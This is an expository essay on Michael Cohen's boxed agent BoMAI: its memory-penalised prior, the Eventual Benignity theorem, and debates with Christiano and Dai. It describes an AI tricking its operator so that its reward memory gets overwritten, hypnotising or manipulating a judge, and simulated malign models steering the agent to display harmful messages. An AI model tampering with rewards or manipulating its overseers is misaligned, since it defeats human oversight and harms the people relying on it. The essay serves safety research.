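By the time the door opens, the operator has typed all the episode's rewards and the computer has stored them, but the stored numbers can still change. Cohen and colleagues therefore compare two models of where the reward comes from. In the operator model, the reward is the number the operator types. In the memory-cell model, it is the number a particular cell in the computer's memory ends up holding.

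As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the two numbers are the same, so no observation favours either model. Their predictions differ only for plans the agent has not tried. One such plan is to trick the operator so that, after he leaves the room, he starts a process that ends with somebody overwriting the cell.

Suppose honest work would earn 70 points in a 100-step episode, and the trick would make the operator leave after the agent had earned 30. An agent that plans with the operator model does the work, because that model predicts only 30 points for the trick. If it plans with the memory-cell model, which predicts up to 100, it tries the trick.

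The theorems about BoMAI's accuracy do not rule this out, because they cover what happens when the agent follows its own plan and when the mentor acts. If neither leads to tampering, the memory-cell model can be perfectly accurate in both cases. Cohen and colleagues draw a general lesson about causal diagrams, which show what can influence what. Their diagram of the room has no path from the agent's actions through the outside world to the current rewards, but the agent can still plan with a model that has one.

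### A machine with two work tapes

The remedy relies on when each model has to compute events outside the box. A world-model must output an episode's rewards during that episode, so if the rewards depend on what happens outside afterwards, it has to work out those events early. The operator model can wait until the episode is over. Cohen and colleagues therefore define world-models with a kind of Turing machine that has little memory for computation during the episode and unlimited memory for computation afterwards.

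The machine reads the agent's actions from one tape and random bits from another, so its predictions can be probabilistic. It writes observations and rewards on an output tape. It also has two work tapes for its calculations, one of limited length $\ell$ and one of unlimited length, and it alternates between two phases:

- During an episode, the machine reads actions, calculates on the bounded tape and writes its output. It cannot move along the unbounded tape.
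- Between episodes, it can use the unbounded tape for as long as it likes, but it cannot write any output.

A machine that implements the operator model can simulate the sealed room on the bounded tape, because the room has only finitely many possible states. When the episode ends, the machine uses the unbounded tape to compute where the operator goes, whom he talks to and what he will be like when he returns. It needs unlimited memory for this because the outside world may be arbitrarily complicated, and the theorems require the true environment to be among the agent's models.

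A machine that implements the memory-cell model has to fit both the room and the relevant outside events on the bounded tape. The prior penalises it for the extra length. In the 2020 version of the design, Cohen and colleagues multiply a model's weight by a constant $\beta$, between 0 and 1, for each cell of the bounded tape:

$$w(\nu)\propto\beta^{\ell}.$$

The weight also depends on the machine's program, in a way they leave open.

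Suppose the operator model needs 1,000 cells, the memory-cell model needs 1,010, and their programs have equal weight. With $\beta=0.5$, the ten extra cells multiply the memory-cell model's weight by $0.5^{10}$, or 1/1,024. The odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the operator model and stay there as long as the two models make the same predictions.

Each cell adds a penalty of $\log_2(1/\beta)$ bits, which is one bit when $\beta=0.5$. If the memory-cell model's program had a 15-bit advantage, this would outweigh the ten-bit penalty and give the model 32 times the weight of the operator model. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 would double the penalty to 20 bits, and the operator model would then have 32 times the weight of the memory-cell model.

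A machine can also store information in its internal states, so the 2021 version of the prior counts those too. Cohen and colleagues define a model's space as $\ell+\log_2 S$, where $S$ is the number of states. A machine with 1,024 states is thus charged for ten more cells. The full prior is

$$w(\nu)\propto\frac{\beta^{\,\ell+\log_2 S}}{S^2N_S},$$

where $N_S$ is the number of machines with $S$ states. Dividing by $N_S$ shares the weight among those machines, and dividing by $S^2$ favours machines with fewer states.

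An earlier draft penalised computing time instead of memory. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Paul Christiano found a way round the penalty. The draft did not count the time a program spent writing the description of a world-model, so a program could calculate the right predictions for the first $N$ episodes in advance, for every possible sequence of actions, and store them in a lookup table. Christiano estimated that the penalty would make no difference until $N$ was far larger than the number of episodes any agent could complete. Cohen agreed that he had not noticed how bad the problem was, and later replaced the prior. The two-tape machine seems to block this trick, because a table is useful during an episode only if it is on the bounded tape, where every cell it uses adds to the memory penalty.

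### Benign models and accurate models

To state the theorem, Cohen and colleagues need to define the difference between the operator model and the memory-cell model. They want "benign" to describe a model whose rewards do not depend on outside events that the current episode's actions cause. They define the term through the things in the real world that the model's output matches, because the output itself is a number in a calculation, which outside events cannot cause.

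A real-world feature is anything about the state of the world that can be expressed as a number from 0 to 1, such as the last reward the operator typed. It must have a value at least once between any two of the agent's actions. A world-model models a feature if, for every sequence of actions, the model's rewards have the same probabilities as the feature would have in the real world. Maximising reward in the model is then the same as maximising the feature in reality.

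A world-model is benign if the feature it models is not affected by any outside event that the current episode's actions cause. The operator model is benign because the door stays shut until all the typing is done. The memory-cell model is not benign, because its feature depends on what the operator does after he leaves, which depends on what the agent told him. A benign model can still represent episode 8's actions as changing the outside world in ways that affect episode 9's rewards, but this gives BoMAI no reason to seek outside influence, because it ignores episode 9's rewards when it plans episode 8.

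These definitions are not fully mathematical. Cohen and colleagues assume that the world has a well-defined state, and say that defining a properly timed feature precisely would be an enormous project. They need such a definition only to be possible in principle. A model that matches no feature at all also counts as non-benign, even if it would not make the agent do anything dangerous.

The theorem also needs a measure of accuracy. A world-model $\nu$ is $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy after episode $i$ if

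$$\sup_A\left|P^\pi_\nu(A\mid h_{<i})-P^\pi_\mu(A\mid h_{<i})\right|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the true environment, $\pi$ is the policy that the agent follows and $A$ is any event in the future. The left-hand side is the total variation distance between the model's predictions and the truth.

This is a very strict standard because $A$ can be an event in the distant future, or one that depends on infinitely many observations. Suppose a coin is fair and a model assigns heads a probability of 0.501 on every toss. The model is almost right about each toss, but it assigns probability 1 to the long-run share of heads being 50.1%, an event whose true probability is zero. Its total variation distance from the truth is therefore 1, the largest possible.

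### The theorem and its proof

The proof depends on Cohen and colleagues' Space Requirements Assumption. They assume that, for small enough $\varepsilon$ and with probability 1, every non-benign model that is $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy uses more space than $\mu$, whichever episode the agent has reached. The idea is that an accurate model has to represent the room, and representing outside events too takes extra memory.

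If the assumption is true, the Eventual Benignity theorem follows:

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}P^{\pi^B}_\mu\!\left[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)}\text{ is benign}\right]=1,$$

where $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is the MAP model at the start of episode $i$ and $\pi^B$ is BoMAI's behaviour. In words, the designers can make it as likely as they wish that the agent plans only with benign models from some episode onwards, provided they make the penalty for memory severe enough. Cohen and colleagues therefore call BoMAI "probably asymptotically unambitious".

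The first step, that the MAP model becomes accurate, uses the same theorem as the result about the agent's own plan. Hutter (2009) proved in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* that the total variation distance between the MAP hypothesis's predictions of the whole future and the truth goes to zero with probability 1. This holds even though the MAP hypothesis can keep changing forever, as in a case Hutter describes where a false hypothesis has probabilities that keep wavering around the true ones.

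This step excludes any model that matches all past data but will later deviate. Suppose a model is correct until episode 1,000,000, when it assigns probability 1 to an observation that cannot occur. Its distance from the truth is 1 from the start, so it is never $\varepsilon$-accurate and cannot remain the MAP model forever.

The agent does not have to foresee the deviation. If every hypothesis predicts one definite sequence, the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data ranks first until an error eliminates it. Only a finite number of hypotheses are simpler than the truth, and each false one eventually makes an error, so the truth ranks first once they have all been eliminated. However, the theorem cannot bound how long this takes. Hutter considers one hypothesis that predicts ones forever and another that predicts $n$ ones followed by zeros. If the second is true, it takes $n$ steps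 to rule out the first, and $n$ can be any number.

This step doesn't rule out the memory-cell model, since that model may never make a false prediction about anything the agent does. The next step rules it out by showing that the MAP model probably ends up using no more space than $\mu$.

Cohen and colleagues treat all the models that use more space than $\mu$ as a single averaged model, $\rho$, with their combined weight. A false model can predict better than the truth for a while by luck, but a large lead is unlikely. Hutter showed that the probability that $\rho$ keeps returning to a lead of at least $c$ to 1 over $\mu$ is at most $1/c$. If $\mu$ starts with more than $c$ times the weight of $\rho$, $\rho$ needs such a lead to overtake it. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the ratio of $\mu$'s weight to $\rho$'s grows without limit, so the probability that a model with more space than $\mu$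 keeps becoming the MAP model also approaches zero.

The penalty this argument requires is much larger than the one in the ten-cell example, because $\mu$ has to outweigh every larger model at once. Suppose that the program for $\mu$ gets a share of $2^{-450}$ of the weight before the memory penalty, using the invented figure from the earlier bit count. Under the 2020 prior, the ratio of $\mu$'s weight to $\rho$'s is then

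$$2^{-450}\,\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}.$$

To limit the chance of failure to 1%, this ratio must be at least 100, so $\beta$ must be about $2^{-457}$. The penalty for each cell would then be 457 bits, more than the penalty for the whole program. With $\beta=0.5$, the ratio is far below 1 and the argument gives no guarantee. The designers would also have to choose $\beta$ without knowing $\mu$'s share. Because $\mu$ needs memory to represent the room, a smaller $\beta$ also gives $\mu$ less starting weight, which weakens the limit on how often the agent calls its mentor.

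The last step combines these results. Consider any history in which the MAP model eventually stays $\varepsilon$-accurate and never again uses more space than $\mu$. By the Space Requirements Assumption, an accurate non-benign model uses more space than $\mu$, so the MAP model must be benign from then on. The accuracy result and the assumption hold with probability 1, and the probability that the space result holds approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches zero.

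In a comment on the earlier draft, Christiano doubted that the theorem needed the part about memory. He argued that an agent planning with the memory-cell model would eventually try to have its memory altered. The two models would then predict different observations, and the false one would lose weight. The agent could therefore act on the false model only a finite number of times, which is all that a theorem about the limit requires. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that did not rely on the agent behaving dangerously and learning from the result. Christiano answered that many other things resemble the memory cell, and he suspected that the theorem excluded them only by such trial and error.

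Cohen has good reason to include the penalty, because one attempt could be enough to cause a disaster. The penalty can make the agent reject the memory-cell model without testing the plan, but only if the assumption is true. The penalty would not affect a non-benign model that needs no extra space.

### Evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on whether larger environments need models with more memory, using OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments for reinforcement learning. They measured an environment's size by the number of dimensions of its state, meaning how many numbers describe the situation at a given moment. They measured memory by the width of the largest hidden layer in an agent's neural network.

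They took agents that scored above the median on Gym's public leaderboard in September 2019 and recorded the one with the smallest network for each environment. They left out environments in which the agent sees raw pixels, where the number of dimensions is a poor measure of size. Several others had no suitable agent. Ten environments remained:

| Environment | State dimension | Width of the largest hidden layer |
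|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Width tends to rise with dimension, and the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.9. But width also differs between tasks with the same number of dimensions, by a factor of four for the two walkers and a factor of two for the two lunar landers. The Hardcore walker adds obstacles, so task difficulty seems to matter as well as state size.

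The measure of memory is also indirect, because these networks choose actions, and an agent can act well without being able to predict its environment. The smallest network on a leaderboard may also be larger than necessary, since the entrants may not have been trying to save memory.

Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They mainly want to show that experiments can bear on the assumption. They suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which would be closer to comparing the room with the room plus the outside world, but they had found no such data.

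Even a clear result from that experiment would not fully establish the assumption, which covers every accurate non-benign model, not just typical ones. The strict definition of accuracy helps by excluding models that save memory by making small errors about the room that recur forever, since the total effect of those errors would make the models inaccurate.

But a model can save memory on actions that the agent never takes. The true environment $\mu$ has to give the right probabilities for the operator's response to any text the agent might display. A model that is accurate on-policy only has to do this for the texts that the agent and its mentor actually use. It could predict responses to all other texts crudely and use the memory it saves to represent outside events. Whether such a model could need less space than $\mu$ depends on how much memory the responses to those other texts take,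 which nobody has measured.

A model might also use the same memory for two purposes. David Krueger won one of the prizes Cohen offered for comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* by suggesting that a model could reuse its simulation of human thoughts to simulate future events. He was commenting on the draft that penalised time, but the worry also applies to memory. An accurate model of the room already has to represent an operator who knows a lot about the world and can imagine what will happen when he leaves. The model might need only a little extra memory to turn his expectations into a rough forecast.

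### What "unambitious" leaves out

The theorem concerns the agent's reasons to affect the outside world. Even with a benign world-model, the agent can still have strong reason to manipulate the operator. Cohen originally called the whole agent "benign". Wei Dai objected that the word was too strong for a system that would hack the operator's mind to get the maximum reward if it could, and suggested "unambitious" as the best alternative he could think of. The published papers call the agent "unambitious" and use "benign" only for world-models.

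Dai thought it more than 90% likely that, in long enough episodes, the best strategy would be hypnosis or something like it. He worried more about a worldview that made the operator feel he should be generous to the agent, or a series of answers that felt deeply insightful and invited more questions. Shorter episodes and answers would reduce the risk but would also limit what the agent could do.

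Cohen suggested dividing the room in two. A second operator, whose only power would be to end the episode, would watch the first for signs of hypnosis. If that failed, the designers could adjust the arrangement and try again. Dai replied that repeated attempts also raise the chance of running into a catastrophic form of manipulation, especially if each adjustment blocks only the last form that worked, and the two did not settle the question.

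Cohen and colleagues also rely on trial and error to deal with deception. They do not consider a convincing but wrong answer dangerous in itself, so designers can tinker until the answers improve, as they do with current systems. For example, operators could follow each proposal with an episode that asks for the best argument that it will fail. As for threats, they note that the operator is free to do nothing after leaving, and that a threat of existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible one the agent could make.

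Dai pointed out that the argument against a proposal would also be optimised to sound good. The operators would need a reply to it, then a reply to the reply, and the number of possible exchanges would grow exponentially. Cohen accepted this, but expected the operators to get better at recognising bad reasoning, until correct arguments became a good way for the agent to convince them.

A variant of BoMAI would leave this search to two agents. It adapts AI debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. One agent argues for "yes" and the other for "no", and a human judge decides who wins. The hope is that false arguments are harder to sustain against an intelligent opponent. In an ordinary debate, either agent would benefit from gaining power in the outside world and using it to force the judge's decision. Cohen and colleagues would therefore put both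 agents and the judge in the sealed room, and make both agents lose if the door opens before the debate ends.

The box does not protect the judge's mind. Dai imagined an agent that is about to lose and warns the judge that the other agent is trying to hack his mind, urging him to read nothing more from it. Listening to the other agent is dangerous if the warning is true, but the judge has to listen to find out if it is false. Cohen first suggested that an agent that makes this request should win only 25% of the time. Dai answered that an agent that really was hacking the judge's mind would then win 75% of the time even when caught.

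Cohen fell back on the assumption that it is easier to expose an attempt to mystify a judge than to make one work, which would let an honest agent defeat the attack by argument. Dai suggested that human judges might have a weakness like a software bug that lets an attacker take over a computer with the right input. If so, an honest opponent's arguments could not stop the attack while the judge kept listening. Dai could find no argument for the assumption in the original debate paper, and Cohen had little to add.

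The other variant, which Cohen and colleagues call "enlightening", drops the operator's rewards. The agent instead tries to help the operator make accurate predictions. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters a probability $q$ that it will happen. The agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

$$\log q\ \text{ if the event happens},\qquad \log(1-q)\ \text{ if it does not}.$$

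If the event happens, an operator who entered 0.8 scores about $-0.32$ (using base-2 logarithms), and one who entered 0.5 scores $-1$. A lie that makes the operator's probabilities less accurate therefore lowers the score.

The agent also has to estimate whether each event will happen. It learns to do this from a log of how earlier events turned out. It models the log as a sequence that its actions cannot influence, so it sees no benefit in rigging the results. It would still need the box, because otherwise it would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

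This was Cohen's original design, which he later simplified into BoMAI. Discussing *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, he described two ways it could be unhelpful. If the events to be predicted were all of the form "this drug will work", a simple scoring rule would reward the agent for telling the operator to predict failure every time, since most drugs fail. An agent asked how to cure cancer might also teach the operator economics instead, because it judged that he had more to learn there. Cohen thought a better scoring rule would fix the drug problem, and that choosing prediction tasks related to the question would make the agent more likely to answer it.

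## Simulated attackers and the boxed agent before the limit

The theorem that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models doesn't cover the period before then. Wei Dai, Paul Christiano and Michael Cohen argued about that period in 2019, in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. The draft they discussed used a prior that penalised a model's computation time. The published prior penalises memory instead, so some of their arguments no longer apply as stated.

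The draft multiplied a model's weight by a constant $\beta$ between 0 and 1 for each step of computation the model could use in an episode. As in the published version, a smaller $\beta$ means a harsher penalty.

### A cheaper model that leads for a while

Dai began with quantum mechanics. The known methods for simulating a quantum system exactly on an ordinary computer can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the system. Cohen replied that this does not affect the theorems, since the number of steps per episode is still finite. Dai thought it could matter a great deal in practice, because an exact physical model might start with so little weight that the agent would never see enough data to rank it first.

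Elsewhere in the discussion, Christiano took $10^{15}$ steps as a conservative minimum for an accurate model, which has to simulate a human being for a whole episode. With $\beta=0.999$, the penalty for that many steps is about 1.4 trillion bits. If a rival model took almost no time to run but predicted each episode one bit worse, the accurate model would need about 1.4 trillion episodes to overtake it.

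Dai worried that the low-compute model leading in the meantime might contain an alien superintelligence that runs efficiently on an ordinary computer and predicts the operator with shortcuts it invented. The alien could choose when to make the model predict a high reward for some manipulative text. BoMAI would then display that text, because it plans with whatever model is in the lead.

### Slower, but perhaps shorter

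Cohen answered by comparing two programs. Program A is whatever method the alien uses to predict the operator. Program B simulates an alien that decides to run A, runs A, and works out when to betray the agent. B does everything A does and more, so it is slower, and the prior should favour A.

Dai replied that B might still be shorter. Writing down a good method for predicting a human on an ordinary computer could take many more bits than describing a world where someone has a reason to invent that method. He compared this with a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star is probably a general intelligence with that goal, rather than a list of every invention needed on the way.

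He also thought that B's slowness would hardly matter if $\beta$ was large enough for the agent to be useful. Suppose the designers raise $\beta$ until the penalty for $10^{15}$ steps is only 100 bits. If simulating the alien takes an extra $10^{12}$ steps, B's added penalty is a tenth of a bit, so the comparison depends almost entirely on program length.

Cohen expected the aliens' method to have a shorter description on its own than a universe plus the improbability of life evolving there and choosing that method. Dai objected that the aliens would have to do the equivalent of our physics, biology and neuroscience, which did not look like one short formula. Cohen granted that Dai might be "more or less right" and put more weight on speed. He was 75% confident that evolving life would make a model extremely slow, and 97% confident that running a predictor on a "virtual machine" inside a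 simulated world would at least double its running time. With $\beta=0.999$, doubling a million-step computation adds a penalty of about 1,440 bits, far more than the 30-bit lead in the earlier bit count.

Christiano denied that the aliens had to accept this slowdown, because a program could let its inhabitants write code for the underlying machine and then hand control to them. He compared this to a bug in simulated physics written in C, where a memory error might let the inhabitants run any C code at full speed. He thought the time penalty would probably rule out whole alien civilisations, but not simpler simulated scientists.

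Cohen pointed out that each world-model in the draft was a separate Turing machine with fixed rules, so its inhabitants could not add rules of their own. Christiano accepted that the trick works only on some machines and that designers could reasonably choose one that prevents it. Dai then suggested that the fixed rules might already include the few routines that take most of the time. Among hypotheses with aliens, those with the right routines built in would rank highest, so the aliens would not have to arrange this themselves.

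Cohen replied that each added routine makes the program longer. He argued that a program with all of them built in amounts to "predict accurately" followed by a betrayal, which is longer than "predict accurately" alone. His critics answered that building in the innermost part of one loop would save almost all the running time. He asked for an example of such a loop, and nobody supplied one.

Christiano also argued that simulating scientists can take fewer bits than describing a fast approximation directly. Suppose exact physics takes $n$ bits to describe and a fast approximation takes $N$ bits, where $N$ is much larger. Simulated scientists need only about $n$ bits, because they can work out the physics and then derive the approximation. Cohen replied that a program without scientists could state the exact physics and search for its best fast approximation. Christiano thought a blind search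 would be far too slow to keep any weight, and he asked for a better search method that no goal-directed reasoner would beat. Cohen offered none, but he noted that many powerful algorithms have short descriptions. Christiano later added that he had misunderstood a detail of the prior, probably that the draft did not count time spent constructing a model.

### Tuning the penalty

If the penalty is harsh enough, the leading model copies random bits to its output, which is harmless but useless. Relaxing the penalty makes the agent more capable, but at some point simulators might take the lead. Cohen therefore recommended approaching the right value of $\beta$ from below.

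Dai saw two problems. Nobody had shown that any value of $\beta$ makes the agent both safe and clever enough to answer questions such as how to build a safe AI system without a box. Even if such values exist, the designers would need to know where the range ends, and they cannot find out by trial and error if one error could be fatal.

He then noticed that the penalty does not grow with time. It applies to each model once, while a model's advantage in accuracy accumulates with every episode. In the example above, replacing $\beta=0.999$ with its square would double the wait for the accurate model, but the agent would still go through increasingly sophisticated models in the meantime. Dai no longer saw why a small $\beta$ should make the agent safe if it ran for long enough.

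Cohen answered that the penalty only needs to decide between equally accurate models, by outweighing any advantage the malign one has in program length. It does not need to outweigh accuracy. Dai asked how one penalty could do this when the honest model might be extremely complex, which would give a growing number of malign models a chance to win. Cohen pointed to the order of the claims in his proof, which finds one value of $\beta$ that works for all the models. That answers Dai's question about the limit, but the proof does not cover the models that lead before the limit.

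Finally, Cohen proposed keeping $\beta$ safely small and adding a minimum computation time. The designers would exclude every model that uses less than the minimum, then raise the minimum each episode until the agent performed at a human level. This would force the agent to consider slower models without weakening the penalty. He thought the approach should be safe if a malign model always takes longer than its honest counterpart by at least some constant factor. Dai and Christiano doubted this condition, and the discussion of $\beta$ ended without agreement.

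### Any finite number of harmful episodes

Christiano's more basic point, which does not depend on the penalty, is that the theorem allows the aliens to cause trouble any finite number of times. Each false prediction lowers their model's probability, so the trouble eventually stops, provided everyone survives long enough for the agent to keep running.

Suppose a malign model starts with $2^{30}$ times the weight of the true one, and both predict the first 999,999 episodes perfectly. In the next episode, an honest answer would earn 70 points. The malign model correctly predicts this, but it also predicts that a certain long message would earn 100, so BoMAI displays the message. The operator reads it and awards 20 points. The malign model gave that result a probability of zero, so it loses all its weight, and the agent plans with the true model from then on.

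This history satisfies the theorem, because the agent uses only benign models after episode 1,000,000. However, the operator has read the message and can leave the room. If the message contains a design for a dangerous machine that looks like a cure for a disease, discarding the model does not stop him from building it. BoMAI displayed the message to earn points and had no incentive to affect anything outside the room, but the simulators chose the message for its effects there.

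The result could be worse if the message persuades the operator to award 100 points. The prediction is then true, so the model incurs no penalty and the simulators can do the same in the next episode. Christiano's argument that the trouble must stop applies only to false predictions about what the agent does.

Another commenter described a model that avoids such false predictions. It predicts rewards correctly for every action that the mentor might take. For other actions, it predicts a reward of zero unless the action suits the simulators. BoMAI then picks the action the simulators prefer, as long as it earns at least as much as the mentor's best action. The model's predictions are false only for actions that neither the agent nor the mentor takes, so no observation contradicts them, and the commenter thought it might remain the MAP model forever.

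Cohen replied that if the model chooses actions for their outside effects, its rewards depend on outside events, so the draft's assumptions exclude the model. The commenter answered that the rewards are correct except for the zeros, and that no outside event causes the zeros. The commenter seems to be right, and the published definition of "benign" does not appear to exclude the model either. The simulators forecast an action's effects before the action is taken, so the forecast is not itself one of those effects. A model that gives the typed reward for approved texts and zero for all others could therefore count as benign while steering the agent.

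### How long the dangerous period lasts

Dai asked for a bound on how many episodes BoMAI needs to become benign. Cohen said the closest thing was an appendix to the draft, which he had not yet thought through carefully. He also acknowledged that the draft did not mention the need to survive until BoMAI became benign. The two published papers prove that, with high probability, there is a last non-benign episode, but neither bounds when it occurs.

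Cohen considered letting the mentor run a fixed number of episodes at the start, which he thought could eliminate the memory-cell model before the agent first acted. The agent's predictions about its own plans would still not be accurate by then, because lengthening the mentor's period also delays the point at which they become accurate. He argued that between the agent's first action and that point, it would have to be confused to be dangerous, as a self-driving car would. He could not think of a plausible model that was dangerous and would also rank first, but he gave this little weight because he had taken months to notice the memory-cell model. The comparison with a car does not fit simulators well, because they would pick the most damaging error available, whereas nobody selects a confused car's errors.

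Cohen and colleagues also argue informally that the agent should be safe early on. They argue that a high probability of eventual unambitiousness does not arise by accident, and suggests "everything is conspiring to make the agent unambitious" throughout its lifetime. The agent should soon learn that opening the door early ends its rewards, and mentors could demonstrate this repeatedly. Because the agent never observes the outside world directly, they expect it to learn about the door well before it can form elaborate plans for what lies outside.

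Dai objected to an earlier version of the passage, writing that the claim about everything conspiring would be misleading if alien superintelligences could control BoMAI before it became benign. Cohen agreed, but did not think they could. In a later note, Cohen said he suspected that the agent is benign for its whole life, though he had not proved it.

The lesson about the door does seem a good reason to expect the agent not to form ambitions about the outside world. It is less relevant to simulators, whose model could perfectly predict that the door will close and the rewards will end. They may also have worked out a great deal about the outside world, so the agent's ignorance of it does not limit them. A theorem about the limit could be reassuring only if something else kept the agent from acting on a false prediction in the meantime, which is what [agents that ask for help when their hypotheses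 disagree] try to do.

### Whether planning with one model helps

Cohen thought the MAP rule gives BoMAI some protection, because malign models cannot combine their posterior weight as they can in a Bayes mixture. He guessed that malign models with a tenth, or even a fiftieth, of the weight in a mixture could together take over the world.

He also thought a malign model would have trouble ranking first, because a program that used the aliens' prediction method without the aliens would probably be shorter.

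Christiano doubted this, as he did in the dispute over the anthropic update, and he did not see how the MAP rule would help either. He argued that, for most possible laws of physics, the same reasoning suggests that the single simplest model will contain such agents. More generally, he argued, picking the top model is much like drawing one at random from the prior, because the top model is whichever happens to be slightly more compressible than the rest. By his argument, if malign models together hold 90% of the weight, the top model has roughly a 90% chance of being malign. The malign models do not need to cooperate, because each one separately adds to that chance.

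Cohen had not realised that Christiano thought a single malign model could plausibly have the largest share. Cohen estimated about a one in five chance that simulators dominated the draft's prior at some finite time, and conceded the point because that is far too high for safety. He said he would not rely on his intuition about the rest.

The two rules also differ in how many errors they permit. Suppose that every hypothesis predicts one definite sequence and that the true one has a prior weight of $2^{-450}$, the invented figure from the bit count. The Bayes mixture can lose at most 450 bits, so it can assign the true next symbol a probability of one half or less at most 450 times. A MAP predictor eliminates at least one higher-ranked hypothesis with each error, but there could be almost $2^{450}$ of those, and each could cause one error when it becomes the top-ranked hypothesis. The MAP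 rule therefore prevents malign models from pooling their weight but allows them to mislead the predictor one after another. This is a worst case, not an estimate of how many errors are likely.

### From a time penalty to a memory penalty

The main exchange took place before the published prior existed, so the comparison below is an inference from that prior's definition. Cohen, Dai and Christiano did not state it. The important difference is that the published prior penalizes a world-model for the memory it uses during an episode but not for computation between episodes.

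Dai's original difficulty with quantum mechanics becomes much less severe. A classical computer can simulate a quantum computer without exponential memory by adding up the contributions of the quantum computer's possible histories one at a time. This may take exponentially long, but the published prior does not penalise computation time.

Rough approximations can still lead if they save memory. With the invented figures used earlier, the argument that BoMAI eventually becomes benign needed a penalty of about 457 bits per cell. A rough model of the operator that needs 1,000 fewer cells than the true model would therefore start 457,000 bits ahead. If it predicted one bit worse per episode, it would keep its lead for 457,000 episodes. With $\beta=0.5$, the same saving would keep it ahead for only 1,000 episodes. The harsh penalty that makes eventual safety more likely can therefore also delay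 it.

Cohen's reply that betrayal takes extra time no longer works, because simulators could do all their planning between episodes on the unlimited tape, without penalty. They would then leave a compact predictor on the bounded tape for the next episode, and the simulated world would stay paused until that episode ended. To betray the agent, they would replace the accurate predictor with a misleading one, which need not be any larger.

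Christiano's point about native speed also no longer matters, but a similar dispute arises over memory. A computer built inside a simulated world might need 100 real cells to store one simulated bit, and that overhead would severely limit a large predictor. A machine that lets its inhabitants write directly to the bounded tape would avoid most of the overhead, but its program would be somewhat longer.

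The lack of a penalty on computation time also helps agent-free programs. Christiano had objected that such a program would take too long to search for a good approximation of physics. Under the published prior, it could try every predictor that fits on the bounded tape and keep the one closest to the exact physics, with no penalty beyond the few bits needed to describe the search. If attackers and agent-free programs can find equally compact predictors this way, the memory penalty is the same for both, and the outcome depends on program length, as it did in the original bit count, which included the bridge rule in the length of the physical hypothesis.

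In 2019 Christiano left open whether a steep enough penalty on computation, such as one on circuit size, might exclude simulators. Cohen and colleagues compare their memory prior to the problem of finding the smallest circuit for a task. But a circuit-size penalty applies to the whole finished circuit, however it was found, while the two-tape machine's penalty applies to the program that produces the predictor and the memory in which it runs. Simulators can therefore still gain from a short program that discovers a good predictor.

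The change of prior does not affect the finite-failures argument, which requires only that a malign model leads once. The change also does not exclude the steering model, which could even save memory because it does not have to predict how the operator would respond to the texts it rejects.

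## Agents that ask for help when their hypotheses disagree

BoMAI plans with one model, so a false prediction in that model can lead directly to an action. Michael Cohen's later designs consult several leading hypotheses at once. If the true hypothesis is among them, acting on a prediction it shares with a malign hypothesis does no extra harm. If the two disagree, the agent can detect this without knowing which is false, and can then avoid the disputed action or ask a human.

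### Planning for the worst case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define a reward-seeking agent that judges each plan by its worst case. At each step the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes models from the top until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the weight. Call this set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$. The agent then follows the policy

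$$\pi^\beta_t=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^\beta}V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}),$$

where $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected future reward of policy $\pi$ under model $\nu$, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

In the earlier example of the harmful message, both models predicted 70 points for an honest answer, but the malign model predicted 100 for the message and the true model predicted 20. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set uses the lowest prediction for each option, so it compares 70 with 20 and gives the honest answer. As long as the true model is in the set, no other model can make a plan look better than it is.

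A model can still make a plan look worse. The steering model from the previous section predicts zero reward for every action the simulators dislike, so an agent that relied on pessimism alone could reject every plan except the simulators' favourite.

The agent has a mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it samples one world-model and one guess at the mentor's policy from its posterior, then calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

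Two of the agent's guarantees are asymptotic, like BoMAI's. With probability 1, its policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter give no finite bound for either.

Their safety guarantee covers the agent's whole life. Let $E$ be an event that has not yet happened, $\mu$ the true environment and $w(\mu)$ its prior weight. Then

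$$P\left[\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}\right]\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on the event. The mentor may still cause $E$.

The proof uses a world-model $\mu_E$ that makes the same predictions as the true model $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ therefore has $c_E$ times the posterior weight of $\mu$. If the weight of $\mu_E$ exceeds $1-\beta$, the set $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ must include it, so any plan that would immediately cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks another plan or defers. This can fail only if the posterior weight of $\mu$ drops too far, and the chance that it ever drops to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$.

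Suppose $\mu$ starts with a weight of one in a thousand and $\mu_E$ with one in a million. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, $\beta$ must be at least 0.99999999.

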